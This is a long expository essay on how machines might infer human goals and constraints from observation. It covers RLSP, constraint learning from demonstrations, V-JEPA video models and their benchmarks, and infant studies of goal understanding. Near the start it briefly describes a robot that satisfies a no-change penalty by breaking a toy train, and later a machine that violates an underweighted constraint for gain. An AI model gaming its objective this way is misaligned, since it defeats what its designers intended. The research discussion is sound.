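The robot that penalized any change broke the toy train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. The robot again fulfilled its instructions literally, although the rule was meant to prevent that. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train whole and didn't mind where it was. In the battery test, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running. RLSP correctly inferred that she wanted the train to run, but it also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, since either preference would explain why she used one up.

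RLSP failed when the vase was far from Alice's route but on the robot's. Alice would never have broken that vase, whether or not she cared about it, so RLSP gave almost no weight to keeping it intact, and the robot walked through it. The robot did avoid the vase when it wasn't given Alice's starting point. Some of the possible starting points would have put the vase in her way, so RLSP treated the unbroken vase as evidence that she had avoided it, although she had never needed to.

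The method also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, the method learns little. If it is too long, the method still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much Alice wants apples, because picking only two in 100 steps looks like a lack of interest.

RLSP needs a full model of how the world works and a handwritten list of features, such as the number of broken vases. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) used learned features instead of the list, and they trained networks to simulate backward from the present. In some cases their method could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot. They also note that even perfect simulation wouldn't reveal every preference. For example, if Bob is too busy to clean his room, its state doesn't show how clean he would like it to be.

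A system trained on video from thousands of homes would see many such snapshots, including many unbroken vases. Each vase is useful only to the extent that the system can tell how easily people could have broken it.

### Constraints that have never been tested

Some disasters rarely appear on video, even though people act to avoid them every day. A driver who stops for a pedestrian could have saved time by driving on. A machine that can predict the collision could infer that the driver wanted to avoid it, without ever having seen one. But if the driver waits for 20 seconds, this shows only that hitting the pedestrian is worse than losing 20 seconds. A machine may be able to gain much more than that by violating the constraint, and it might do so if it has learned too small a penalty.

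Some catastrophes would never have benefited anyone, so no one has had to hold back from causing them. Everyone needs oxygen in the atmosphere, for example, but no one put it there, so RLSP would not infer that people want it. Shah and colleagues, who give this example, think the problem matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems.

A machine may also have tools that people lack, such as a hose strong enough to strip the glaze off a cup. If it rules out everything it hasn't seen people do, it will avoid both the hose and the harmless tray. Kim and colleagues object that a method of this kind, which treats all unseen behavior as unsafe, can do very badly on new tasks. If the machine instead rules out only what people could have gained from but chose not to do, it will allow both the tray and the hose.

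Whether the constraint carries over depends on how the machine represents it. "Keep the cups undamaged" still applies when the machine uses the hose, but "don't sweep your arm across the table" doesn't. To apply their constraint to a robot with a different body, Anwar and colleagues had to retrain the network to use only the robot's position, because its other inputs described the first robot's legs. They knew which inputs the two robots shared, whereas a machine with a new tool would have to work out for itself which part of people's caution still applies.

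Laws and habits cause a different problem because recorded behavior doesn't distinguish them from physical limits. Scobee and Sastry use the example of a car that never goes above 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates beyond a certain rate because its engine is too weak. Their method treats both as constraints. A car with a stronger engine can accelerate faster but should still stay within the speed limit.

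Their method also requires every demonstration to respect a constraint, so a single speeding driver would keep it from inferring the speed limit. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) learns soft constraints, which people may sometimes break. Soft constraints suit real drivers better, but if people slow down mostly near police cars, a machine could learn that the goal is to avoid the police.

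A detour is weaker evidence of an unstated constraint when it is habitual. If a woman has walked around the same spot for years, she may no longer think of the shorter route, or the vase that once stood there may be gone. The observer would still count every crossing as a new decision to protect something.

### Accidents, repairs and reproach

Video of things going wrong might show some of the constraints that ordinary behavior doesn't. This is conjecture, and it depends partly on whether a system trained on video can recognize a failed action.

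Repairs may be the most useful evidence because an observer can see how much effort they take. Someone who spends an hour gluing a vase back together shows that having it whole is worth about an hour of work to them, far more than a two-step detour around it could show. A repair is evidence even if the vase was never in anyone's way. Noisy rationality applies to gluing as well as to walking, so reasoning about repairs would need no new theory. But people also throw away broken things they wish had stayed whole, so the absence of a repair would prove little.

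Reproach could show what people want from others. If a guest puts a hot pan on a wooden table and the host rushes over to move it, the host's reaction reveals a constraint that went untested until the guest put the pan down. A system might learn from many such scenes that people object to damage regardless of which tool caused it, which would help it anticipate objections when a machine does a task in a new way. An apology, such as coming back with a replacement, could show that the person who did the damage accepts the objection.

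Much of this happens in words, however. Without speech, a scolding is just an angry face and a pointing hand, and the system has to infer whether the host is upset about the pan, the noise, or something the guest did an hour ago. The available videos may also be misleading, since people share accidents partly because they are funny. A system trained on clips of people laughing at a collapsing cake might infer that they wanted it to collapse.

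Researchers could test the idea by training two copies of a model on household video, with all accidents and their aftermath removed from one copy's data. They could then compare how well each copy predicts which unfamiliar actions people would try to stop.

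## What video-trained models learn about human intentions

A model could learn from people's accidents and repairs only if it could tell what they had been trying to do. Meta's V-JEPA models are good candidates for studying this ability because they learn from video without captions, speech or labels. Meta's researchers didn't design them to infer goals, so the evidence has to come from their predictions and from what other networks can extract from their internal representations.

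### Filling in the hidden parts of a video

V-JEPA 2 uses self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the data itself. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how it works. Software cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels, and hides some of them at random. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, their representations. A second network, the predictor, takes these representations and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the representations of the hidden blocks. Training adjusts both networks to minimize this error:

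‖ predictor(encoder(visible blocks), hidden positions) − target encoder(whole clip) ‖₁

The bars denote the sum of absolute differences over the hidden blocks only. The target encoder is a copy of the encoder, but it processes the complete clip, and its weights are a slow running average of the encoder's weights. Without this precaution, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every block the same numbers, and the representations would be useless.

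V-JEPA 2 predicts representations instead of pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Its training favors keeping information that makes the rest of the clip more predictable, which might include what a person is trying to do.

The largest encoder has about 1 billion parameters. It was trained on more than 1 million hours of internet video, including 134,000 hours of YouTube tutorials, and on a million still images. The clips had 16 frames for most of the training and 64 in the last phase. The model received no text, but categories chosen by people had some indirect influence because the researchers filtered the largest video collection to resemble several action-recognition datasets. These included the training videos, but not the validation videos, of the kitchen benchmark on which they later tested the model.

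### When a goal improves the prediction

Training could push such a model to represent goals, as an example with invented numbers shows. The model must predict a later part of a clip in which a woman carries a cup. In similar clips, 70% of people go to the sink and 30% go to a shelf, and the representations of these two futures differ by 10 units. If error is measured by absolute differences, the best single guess is the more common future, so a model that can't tell where she is going predicts the sink and has an average error of 3. If it could work out her destination from her gaze and her grip on the cup, the error would fall toward zero.

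Knowing her goal helps much less over a shorter interval. Two frames later she will be in almost the same place whatever her goal, so the futures might differ by only 0.1 units, and knowing the goal would reduce the average error by 0.03. The hidden blocks can also come from the middle of a clip. If a later frame shows her at the sink, the model can fill in the walk without inferring anything from her gaze.

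Like a policy that copies people's actions, the model gains much less from representing her wish to keep the cups intact than from representing whether she is taking them to the sink or the shelf. If one person in 100,000 sweeps the cups off the table, recognizing that person in advance would reduce the model's average error by only 0.0001 units, 30,000 times less than distinguishing between the two destinations would.

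### The next action in a kitchen

Researchers have tested whether V-JEPA 2's representations help predict what people will do next. They used EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a benchmark of about 100 hours of video that people recorded with head-mounted cameras in 45 kitchens. Annotators labeled about 90,000 actions in the video, each with a verb and a noun, such as "wash" and "plate". The labels combine 97 verbs and 300 nouns in 3,568 ways. A model receives a clip that stops one second before an action begins, and it has to name the action.

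V-JEPA 2 can't name anything by itself, so Assran and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that takes the representations of a larger, frozen model as input. The encoder represents the four seconds before the cutoff, and the predictor estimates the representation of the frame one second later. The probe uses both and learns from the labeled examples to predict the verb, the noun and their combination.

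The measure is mean-class recall-at-5. The model gives five guesses, and for each kind of action the researchers count how often the right answer is among them. They average these rates over the kinds of action, so rare ones count as much as common ones. If the model gets 90% of a thousand cases of "take plate" right and 10% of ten cases of "water plant", its score across the two is 50%. Five random guesses among all 3,568 combinations would score about 0.14%.

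Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with systems built for this task, including InAViT, which models how hands interact with objects, and PlausiVL, which uses a large language model. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, later tested an improved version in the same way. These are the scores on the validation set:

| Model | Parameters | Verb | Noun | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
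| InAViT | 160 million | 51.9 | 52.0 | 25.8 |
| PlausiVL | 8 billion | 55.6 | 54.2 | 27.6 |
| V-JEPA 2, small | 300 million | 57.8 | 53.8 | 32.7 |
| V-JEPA 2, best | 1 billion | 63.6 | 57.1 | 39.7 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 1 billion | 63.6 | 56.2 | 38.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 2 billion | 64.3 | 59.9 | 40.8 |

Even the small V-JEPA 2 did better than PlausiVL, which is more than 20 times larger. The improvement from V-JEPA 2 to 2.1 seems to come more from size than from the new training method, since the newer model scored lower at 1 billion parameters.

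### A smaller lead on the hidden test

The benchmark also has a test set with hidden labels. The two best entries in the 2026 challenge used frozen V-JEPA 2.1 representations. *JFAA* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 27.95, and *TAP-JEPA* (Wang and Xu, 2026) scored 27.91.

These scores are much lower than on the validation set, where JFAA's probes reached 39.6. The hidden test may be harder, but an entry under InAViT's name scored 23.75 on it, only about 2 points below InAViT's published validation score. The V-JEPA system's lead over InAViT therefore shrank from about 14 points to about 4. Chu and colleagues chose the best of many probes by their validation scores, which would inflate those scores somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the change. Unfamiliar people don't seem to be the cause either, because JFAA scored 30.90 on participants absent from the training data. The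 hidden-test scores are the safer guide to how well these models anticipate actions.

Some of the mistakes are reasonable. In one clip with an onion in view, TAP-JEPA predicted "take onion" when the person was about to cut it. JFAA predicted "wash plate" when the person at the sink washed a cloth. In another clip, V-JEPA 2 correctly ranked "wash sink" first, but "turn on water", which was also among its predictions, would have been just as sensible. These predictions fit the room and the objects, but they don't show that the model had inferred what this particular person was doing.

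### What the probe can show

A good score means that a probe can predict the next action from V-JEPA 2's representations, not that the model had sorted behavior into "wash" and "cut" before the probe learned those categories from tens of thousands of labeled examples. The labels are one way language can enter, and they limit the answers to actions that annotators had named. Assran and colleagues note that the probe can't predict a category missing from its training data, and that they don't know how well the model would do outside kitchens.

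The probe also seems to depend mostly on what is in the scene. When Assran and colleagues gave it only the encoder's representation of the visible frames, it did nearly as well as when they added the forecast. It did much worse with the forecast alone. They conclude that the benchmark mostly tests understanding of what is happening and, to a lesser extent, forecasting.

In the Ego4D benchmark, a model has to mark the object a person will touch next, name the object and the action, and predict the time of contact. Mur-Labadia and colleagues trained similar probes on V-JEPA 2.1 and on DINOv3, an encoder for still images. When only the object and the verb had to be right, DINOv3 scored 17.4 and V-JEPA 2.1 scored 17.2. When the predicted time also had to be right to within a quarter of a second, DINOv3 scored 5.68 and V-JEPA 2.1 scored 7.71. This suggests that learning from video helped more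 with predicting when people act than with predicting what they do, though the comparison isn't clean because the DINOv3 model was larger.

Performance on the kitchen benchmark also fell sharply as Assran and colleagues lengthened the interval from one second to ten. Some decline is inevitable because people have more time to do something unexpected. But knowing a person's goal should help most at longer intervals, when their current movement is little help in predicting what they will do. Someone who knows that a woman is clearing the table can predict that all the cups will probably be in the sink in a minute, even without knowing which one she will pick up next. The benchmark tests only predictions of single actions, so it doesn't measure that kind of knowledge.

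Even a perfect score would not tell us the purpose of an action. Suppose the probe predicts "wash cup". The woman may want the cup for tea, or she may be tidying up before guests arrive. A helper should put the clean cup beside the kettle in the first case and in the cupboard in the second. Predicting her next action is enough to stay out of her way, but a helper must know why she wants the cup washed to decide where to put it.

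### Impossible objects

There is better evidence that video alone can teach a model about objects. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested the first V-JEPA without a probe or any labels. They used pairs of videos that differ in one physical event, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a screen comes out again or never reappears. The model predicts the representation of the coming frames, and the researchers measure how far the prediction is from what follows. The model passes a pair if its error is larger for the impossible video.

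V-JEPA passed 98% of the pairs in the IntPhys benchmark, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. Guessing would give 50% on each. Untrained networks with the same design did little better than guessing, and neither did a model that predicts pixels or two language models that could process video, although newer models have since replaced those two language models. V-JEPA did better than chance even after training on only about a week of video.

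In a more detailed analysis with a smaller V-JEPA, the untrained networks used as a control passed 58% of GRASP's tests of whether an unsupported object should fall, apparently because superficial differences between the videos revealed some answers. The trained model passed 98%, but it was not significantly better than untrained networks at recognizing that solid objects can't pass through each other or at predicting collisions. Both abilities matter for a machine that has to predict the result of sweeping cups off a table.

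All these tests concern objects. A comparable test for agents would need pairs of videos in which everything is physically possible but only one action makes sense for the person's goal. For example, a woman who has been carrying cups to the sink might walk around a chair that blocks her way in one video, and take the same detour in the other after someone has moved the chair aside. If the model predicts that people will take efficient routes to their goals, its error should be larger for the pointless detour. Psychologists have used scenes like this with infants. Researchers testing a model would have to rule out simpler explanations, such as a general tendency to predict straight paths, but they wouldn't need anyone to label the goal.

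Passing a test would not show how the model represents the relevant information. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido et al., 2026) used probes at every layer of V-JEPA 2 to study this. Information that distinguishes possible from impossible videos and information about the direction of motion both appear about a third of the way through the encoder. The probes found the two kinds of information in nearly separate parts of the representation, whereas a model that worked like a physics engine would presumably use the same record of direction for both tasks. Both kinds did depend on some of the same attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a video.

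If knowledge about people has the same structure, a model might predict a person's next step from one set of features and her next grasp from another, with no single representation of her goal underlying both. It could still predict her actions well, but it would be harder to extract her goal in order to choose a different method of achieving it, such as carrying all four cups on a tray. The same study found that information about physics was clearest in the middle layers and weaker near the output. The kitchen probes read the encoder's output, so they may have missed some of what V-JEPA 2 had learned about people.

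### When an action stops being intentional

A person's goal is easiest to see when they fail to reach it. In *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) collected "fail" videos from the web and had annotators mark the moment when the action stops being intentional. Their three tasks were to classify an action as intentional or not, find the moment of transition, and predict shortly beforehand that something is about to go wrong. They wanted to study the intent behind actions because most work on action recognition had dealt only with physical movement.

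Epstein and colleagues also studied whether a model could learn about intention from the order of events, since intentional action usually comes before unintentional action. This method needs no labels because the video itself supplies the order. However, a model could find the moment when an action becomes unintentional without inferring the person's goal. Fail videos usually show an intended action followed by a fall, so a model that had learned to detect sudden loss of balance would do well even if it couldn't tell a failed dive from a failed attempt to walk along a wall.

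Two additions would make the task harder to solve this way. Videos of stunt performers falling on purpose would show whether the model treats every fall as a mistake. Videos of mistakes that involve no sudden movement would show whether it takes them for intended actions. For example, when the woman in the kitchen overlooks a cup behind the vase, only someone who knows that she wants to clear the table can see that anything has gone wrong. People are unlikely to post that as a fail video, so a model trained on fail videos would have few examples of the kind of mistake a household robot most needs to recognize.

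### From a stated belief to a filmed action

Video generators offer another way to test for an understanding of intentions, because they have to show what a person does next. In *MindWorldBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a still image of a person and a text prompt describing what that person perceives, believes or wants. The prompt never mentions an action. In one case, a man believes something is in a particular box, but the box is empty. The video should show him opening it and finding nothing.

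The benchmark has 744 prompts for 372 images. Paired prompts use the same image but describe different mental states, such as a false belief and a true one, so a model can't succeed on both by animating the picture in the most obvious way. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, scored the videos. On a sample of 100, its judgments of the person's intention matched those of the majority of ten human experts 92% of the time. The table shows five of the models. "Intention" is the percentage of videos in which the action fits the mental state. "World state" is the percentage in which the scene afterward is still consistent with the facts, for example that an empty box is still empty.

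| Model | Visual quality (1–5) | Plausibility (1–5) | Intention | World state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Kling V3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 47.2% | 66.3% |
| Wan 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 39.0% | 59.9% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 23.0% | 68.3% |
| LTX 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 11.9% | 58.7% |

Veo 3.1 scored highest on intention but lowest on visual quality. LTX 2.3 made attractive, plausible videos, but the people in them seldom acted on their beliefs and desires. Li and colleagues report that models often show people acting on the true state of the world instead of on what they believe, an error the paper calls "Omniscient Bias". An observer who made the same error would misread a woman who looks for a cup in the wrong cupboard because she believes it is there.

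The low scores overstate how badly the models reason about minds. If the two prompts in each pair call for different actions, a model that ignored the mental state but always showed one of the two actions would score 50%. Ten of the 11 models scored less than that, so many of their videos must have shown neither action. A video of a person just standing there gives no evidence about how the model interpreted the prompt. Li and colleagues also report that Wan 2.6 got both prompts right in 51.1% of pairs but was right on only 39.0% of prompts overall, which is impossible if the pairs cover all the prompts.

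This test relies heavily on language. The prompt states what the person believes or wants, which an observer without language would have to infer. A model could fail because it misread the prompt, or succeed by using what it learned from captions. MindWorldBench also tests whether a model can predict actions from mental states, whereas inferring a goal means working from actions back to mental states. The two are related, since inverse planning depends on predicting how someone with a given belief would act. But the results provide little evidence about what a model could learn about beliefs by watching people.

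### Nearly identical scenes

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of images to test whether video generators take the details of a scene into account. The scenes contain physical processes and no human goals. In one pair, a box sits at the edge of a table, and moving it a few millimeters decides whether it falls. The model has to continue both images correctly to pass. Guessing would get both outcomes right 25% of the time.

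The best of 11 models passed 18.3% of 300 pairs, and no model passed more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. These scores are below chance mainly because the models tended to show the same outcome for both images in a pair. When the outcome was clear, they did this in 72% of the real-looking pairs and 89% of the simulated ones. Unclear videos also lowered the scores because the researchers counted them as failures.

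A model could pass some pairs just by reacting to any change in the image. To test for this, Luo and colleagues used rows of four images in which the object moves by equal steps, but only the middle step changes the outcome. All 11 models changed their predictions about as often on the outer steps as on the middle one. Gemini 3.6 Flash, answering in text, changed its prediction on 61% of the middle steps and only 15% of the outer ones, so the information was available in the images.

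The text prompts described the situation and the possible outcomes without saying which would happen. When the researchers added the correct outcome to the prompt, the best score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, so the models could often generate the right outcome once the prompt stated it. A model's videos can therefore be a misleading test of whether it infers goals. It might produce a perfect video of a woman carrying cups to the sink because the prompt or the kitchen suggested it, without using anything in her behavior.

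These results are compatible with V-JEPA's success with impossible objects, because V-JEPA wasn't among the 11 models and had a different task. Noticing after the fact that a ball has vanished requires only a rough expectation, while predicting whether a box will fall requires knowing how far it sticks out over the edge. An observer of people often needs that more precise kind of knowledge, because reaching for a cup to drink from it and reaching to move it out of the way may look alike until the last moment.

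### Goals or regularities

The evidence doesn't settle whether the video models represent people's goals or have only learned which movements usually occur in which settings. The best argument for goals is that representing them would help with prediction, and larger V-JEPA 2 models do predict people's actions better. The kitchen results also carry over to unfamiliar participants, so the models haven't just memorized individual people's habits. But knowing that people at a sink with a dirty plate tend to wash it would produce the same results. The forecast adds little, still images work well, and performance declines at longer intervals, all of which fit this second explanation slightly better. None of these findings rules out that the models also represent some simple goals, such as which object a hand is moving toward.

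Researchers could separate the two explanations by adapting the Flip Test to people. They would record pairs of scenes that begin differently but end with the same four seconds of video. In one scene the woman has just filled a kettle, and in the other she has cleared away plates. She then picks up the same cup in the same way. A model that uses only the setting and her current movement has to make the same prediction for both scenes, while a model that represents her goal should predict tea after the kettle and washing up after the plates. Researchers should also record pairs that differ only in something irrelevant to her goal, such as the color of the kettle, to check that the prediction stays the same. The models would need to process longer clips than the four seconds used in the kitchen tests.

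Obstacles would provide a second kind of evidence. If a chair blocks the woman's usual route to the sink, a model that has learned only her usual movements should predict that she stops or bumps into it, while a model that represents the sink as her destination should predict a new route. The test should use rooms and obstacles that the model hasn't encountered together, since people walk around chairs in many videos. Researchers should also run the same tests on untrained networks and encoders for still images, to show how much of the result comes from learning about behavior over time.

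Researchers could also change the model's representation directly. If they found features that seemed to stand for "going to the sink" and replaced them with features for "going to the shelf", the predicted route, grasp and final position of the cup should all change together. The simulated-pedestrian network allowed edits like this because its designers had separated preferences from beliefs. Such edits would be harder in V-JEPA 2. Joseph and colleagues had to adjust dozens of dimensions at once just to change the direction of a moving ball.

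All three tests concern what a person is trying to reach, so a model could pass them without representing what she wants to avoid. Prediction error alone can't show whether it does, because a model trained on ordinary kitchens should have a large error when someone sweeps the cups onto the floor, which people almost never do. A fairer test would compare this with something equally unusual but harmless, such as carrying the cups on a baking sheet. If the two errors were about the same, the model would have learned only what people usually do. A larger error for the sweep could mean the model represents what she wants to avoid, but flying cups might also just be harder to predict. To check that, researchers could show the model someone sweeping plastic cups into a box.

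## What infants and animals understand of goals without language

Infants treat people's actions as directed at goals months before they say a word. They are the best evidence that an observer can infer goals without language, although they hear speech every day and many 18-month-olds understand dozens of words. Six-month-olds, however, understand too little speech to have been told what reaching is for.

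### A bear and a ball

Infants can't report what they expect, so researchers measure how long infants look at events. An infant who sees the same event repeatedly looks at it less each time. The researchers then show two changed versions of the event. If infants look longer at one, it presumably departs more from what they expected.

The psychologist Amanda Woodward used this method in 1998. Infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a teddy bear on the left with a ball on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys, and the hand reached either right for the bear or left, as before, for the ball. Infants of six and nine months looked longer at the reach for the ball, although the movement was familiar. Five-month-olds showed the same pattern more weakly, and nine-month-olds didn't show it when an arm-sized object, rather than a hand, touched the toy. Woo, Liu and Spelke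 write in *Open-Minded, Not Naïve* (2021) that many laboratories have replicated the main finding.

Three-month-olds look equally long at both reaches. They can't yet pick things up without help, so one explanation is that infants understand reaching only once they can do it. Woo and colleagues tested another possibility, that the display is ambiguous. If the bear is always on the left, the person may want the bear or whatever is on the left. In their first experiment, the toys changed color and a bell rang when the person touched one, to show that the reach had an effect. The 20 infants still looked equally long, at 21.5 and 21.3 seconds. In the second experiment, with 24 infants, the toys also kept switching places while the person always chose the same one. This time the infants looked longer when he reached for the other toy. Like an IRL system, they needed to see the same preference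 in more than one situation.

### A jump with nothing to jump over

An infant might pass Woodward's test just by associating a hand with a toy. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) proposes a stricter test. An observer who sees an action as a means to a goal should not expect the action when the goal no longer requires it.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) had already reported such a test. Infants watched an animated ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. The researchers then removed the obstacle, and the ball either jumped as before or went straight across. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump, although they had just seen it many times. Csibra reports the same result for nine-month-olds. In a control version, the obstacle stood behind the moving ball from the start, so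 the jump served no purpose, and the difference in looking time disappeared. The infants seem to have attributed a goal only when the movement was an efficient way to reach it.

Infants can also infer a goal they never see anyone reach. In another animation, a big ball followed a small one off the screen, making a detour around a gap that only the small ball could fit through. When the researchers widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the big ball still made the detour. When the researchers revealed the area that had been off screen and the small ball stopped there, infants looked longer if the big ball rolled past it. Both results make sense if the infants had concluded that the big ball was trying to catch the small one.

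Efficiency also affects what infants copy. Most 14-month-olds who see an adult switch on a light box with her forehead later use their own foreheads. Only a minority do so if the adult was holding a blanket around her shoulders with both hands. The others presumably conclude that she used her head because her hands were busy. A policy trained by behavioral cloning would copy the forehead action in both cases, unless its data showed what people do when their hands are free.

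Csibra doesn't think any of this requires infants to know that other people have minds. He thinks an infant only needs to check whether an action is an efficient way to reach the end state in those surroundings, which he calls the teleological stance. This resembles the inverse planning in the maze experiments, but without any beliefs in the model. If he is right, a machine could infer simple goals without representing thoughts, but it would have trouble inferring the goal of a woman who looks for a cup in the wrong cupboard because she thinks it is there.

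### Finishing what an adult tried to do

All the goals so far were places or objects in plain view. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) asked whether children could infer a result they had never seen. He tested forty 18-month-olds, in four groups of ten, with five objects built in the laboratory so that no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when someone pulled hard on both ends.

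The first group saw the adult pull the dumbbell apart. The second saw him try three times and fail, as his hand slipped off one end and then the other. The other children either saw no demonstration or watched him handle the objects without performing or attempting the target action. He said nothing about the task and didn't look frustrated. Each child then had 20 seconds with the object.

Children who had only seen an adult fail at an action tended to perform the action he had intended rather than repeat his mistake. In a second experiment, children who watched a mechanical device make the same movements as the adult's hands did not perform the intended action.

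The child has to set aside what happened and work out what should have happened, which is close to what a household robot needs to do when the woman spills tea. This ability seems to develop late. According to Csibra, 12-month-olds fail at Meltzoff's task, though he suggests that even if they can work out the goal, replacing an outcome they saw with one they have to imagine may be too hard for them. The failed attempts were also easy to interpret, because each missed in a different direction and the spot between the misses was a natural guess.

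### Picking up the marker

To help someone, a child has to know what the person is trying to do and what is in the way. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested 24 infants aged 18 months using ten situations in which an adult had a problem. In one, he dropped a marker and reached for it without success. In another, he walked into a closed cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Each situation had a control version with nearly the same movements but no problem. For example, he threw the marker down on purpose. Every child saw five situations with the problem and five without.

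In six of the ten situations, the children helped significantly more often when there was a problem. Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once, and they took 5.2 seconds on average to do so. The adult didn't look at the child for the first ten seconds, when 84% of the helping occurred, and didn't mention the problem for the first twenty. The children never received praise or a reward for helping.

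The controls matter most here because a marker on the floor looks the same whether someone dropped it or threw it, yet the children mostly returned it only when it had been dropped. They distinguished a mistake from an intended result using evidence that a camera would also record, such as the outstretched arm. According to Warneken (2009), such helping begins at 14 months or earlier, but it is inconsistent at first. Toddlers who can tell which of two toys a person wants often can't use this to give the right kind of help until well into their second year.

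Warneken and Tomasello gave similar problems to three young, human-raised chimpanzees. When the caretaker was reaching for something, the chimpanzees fetched it in 24 of 39 trials, compared with 3 of 39 in the control version. They didn't reliably help with closed doors, wrong results or wrong methods. An outstretched arm points at its goal, but the man at the cabinet doesn't point at his, so the difference may lie in how much the helper has to infer. It may also lie in motivation, and three animals are too few to tell. In *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) later found that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, with or without a reward.

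### Results that have weakened

Infant studies are usually small, and some famous findings have not been replicated. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that nearly all the infants they tested preferred a puppet that had pushed a climber up a hill to one that had pushed it down. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that repeats such studies on a large scale, repeated the experiment with 567 infants in 37 laboratories. About 49% chose the helper, which is no better than chance. The infants may have understood the climber's goal but not cared who had helped, so the result is mainly evidence against an early preference for helpers.

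The evidence that very young children understand false beliefs has also weakened. In these experiments, researchers use eye tracking to see whether toddlers look in anticipation at the place where a person wrongly believes an object to be. Several laboratories have failed to reproduce the original results, so a second ManyBabies project set up an easier comparison between a person who saw where something went and a person who didn't. The evidence that very young children understand object goals and efficient action is considerably stronger than the evidence that they understand beliefs.

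### The same displays for machines

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned these experiments into a test for machines. Simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarization trials, in which an agent shows what it tends to do, then a test trial with an expected or an unexpected ending. Scoring works as in V-JEPA's tests with impossible objects, so guessing gives 50%.

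The five sets of tasks cover whether a model expects an agent:

- to go for the same object after the objects trade places, as in Woodward's study
- to have its own preferences, which tell an observer nothing about a newcomer's
- to settle for the other object when walls close off its favorite
- to fetch a key only when a barrier makes the key necessary
- to take an efficient path, unless it has already shown that it doesn't

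Gandhi and colleagues provided 28,000 training episodes that contained every element of the test, but never in the combinations the test used. They trained one network to predict the next video frame and used behavioral cloning to train two others to predict the agent's actions. All three designs drew on ToMnet. The last column of the table is for a later model from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022).

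| Task set | Video network | Cloning, recurrent | Cloning, simpler | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred object | 47.6 | 48.3 | 26.3 | 99.7 |
| Separate agents | 50.3 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 74.0 | 81.6 | 76.9 | 99.7 |
| Key and barrier | 79.9 | 77.9 | 67.0 | 98.5 |
| Efficient path | 83.1 | 82.5 | 88.8 | 96.0 |

The networks' better scores are misleading. On efficient paths, the video network scored over 99% on two of the three subtests and 50.1% on the third, which checks whether a model stops predicting efficient paths for an agent that has wandered for eight trials. On the key tasks, it scored 99.7% with no barrier and 62.9% when a barrier blocked the object. The rule "go straight to the object" would produce much the same pattern. On the preference tasks, the video and recurrent networks mostly predicted that the agent would go to whichever object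 was closer. The simpler cloning network scored well below chance because it had treated the agent's preference as one for a place rather than an object, which is the mistake that Woodward's infants avoid.

Stojnić and colleagues (2023) showed the benchmark's displays to 11-month-olds. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) summarizes the results: infants expected the agent to go for an object, whereas AI models often predicted a location. The infants had no equivalent of the 28,000 training episodes, though they had spent most of a year watching people. The networks in the table are from 2021, and researchers have since tried transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on the same tasks.

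### Two assumptions that solve the benchmark

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model assumes that every agent has preferences among objects and some degree of efficiency, the β of noisy rationality, and that both stay the same from one trial to the next. These assumptions, which the networks had failed to learn, are built into the model. It starts with a prior distribution over each agent's preferences and efficiency and updates it by Bayes' rule.

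Suppose the model starts with a count of one choice for each of two objects. After an agent chooses the blue object eight times, the model assigns a probability of 9/10 to blue on the next choice. For a new agent, the probability is 1/2, which accounts for the results of tasks that introduce one. If walls surround the blue object, the model removes it from the options and predicts the other object. After eight needless detours, the model infers a low β, so a ninth detour is not improbable.

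The model scores an ending by combining three kinds of surprise: a change in the inferred goal, a change in the inferred efficiency, and movements it can't explain. The researchers tuned the weight of each on a separate set of synthetic episodes.

These results show which assumptions are enough for the benchmark, but not whether a system could learn them from video. The model received the positions of the shapes as data, along with handwritten rules for what walls and keys do. The possible goals were also limited to the objects on the grid. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that writing such a model for a kitchen would be far more work.

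### Girls and suitcases

Treger and Ullman asked whether the built-in part could be as small as the distinction between animate and inanimate things. They trained pairs of networks on sequences of pictures in which an actor moves to one of two objects and the objects then trade places. An animate actor, such as a girl, follows the object, while an inanimate one, such as a suitcase, goes back to the same place. With 320 training examples, a network that also received the label "animate" or "inanimate" reached 100% accuracy, compared with about 80% for a network without it.

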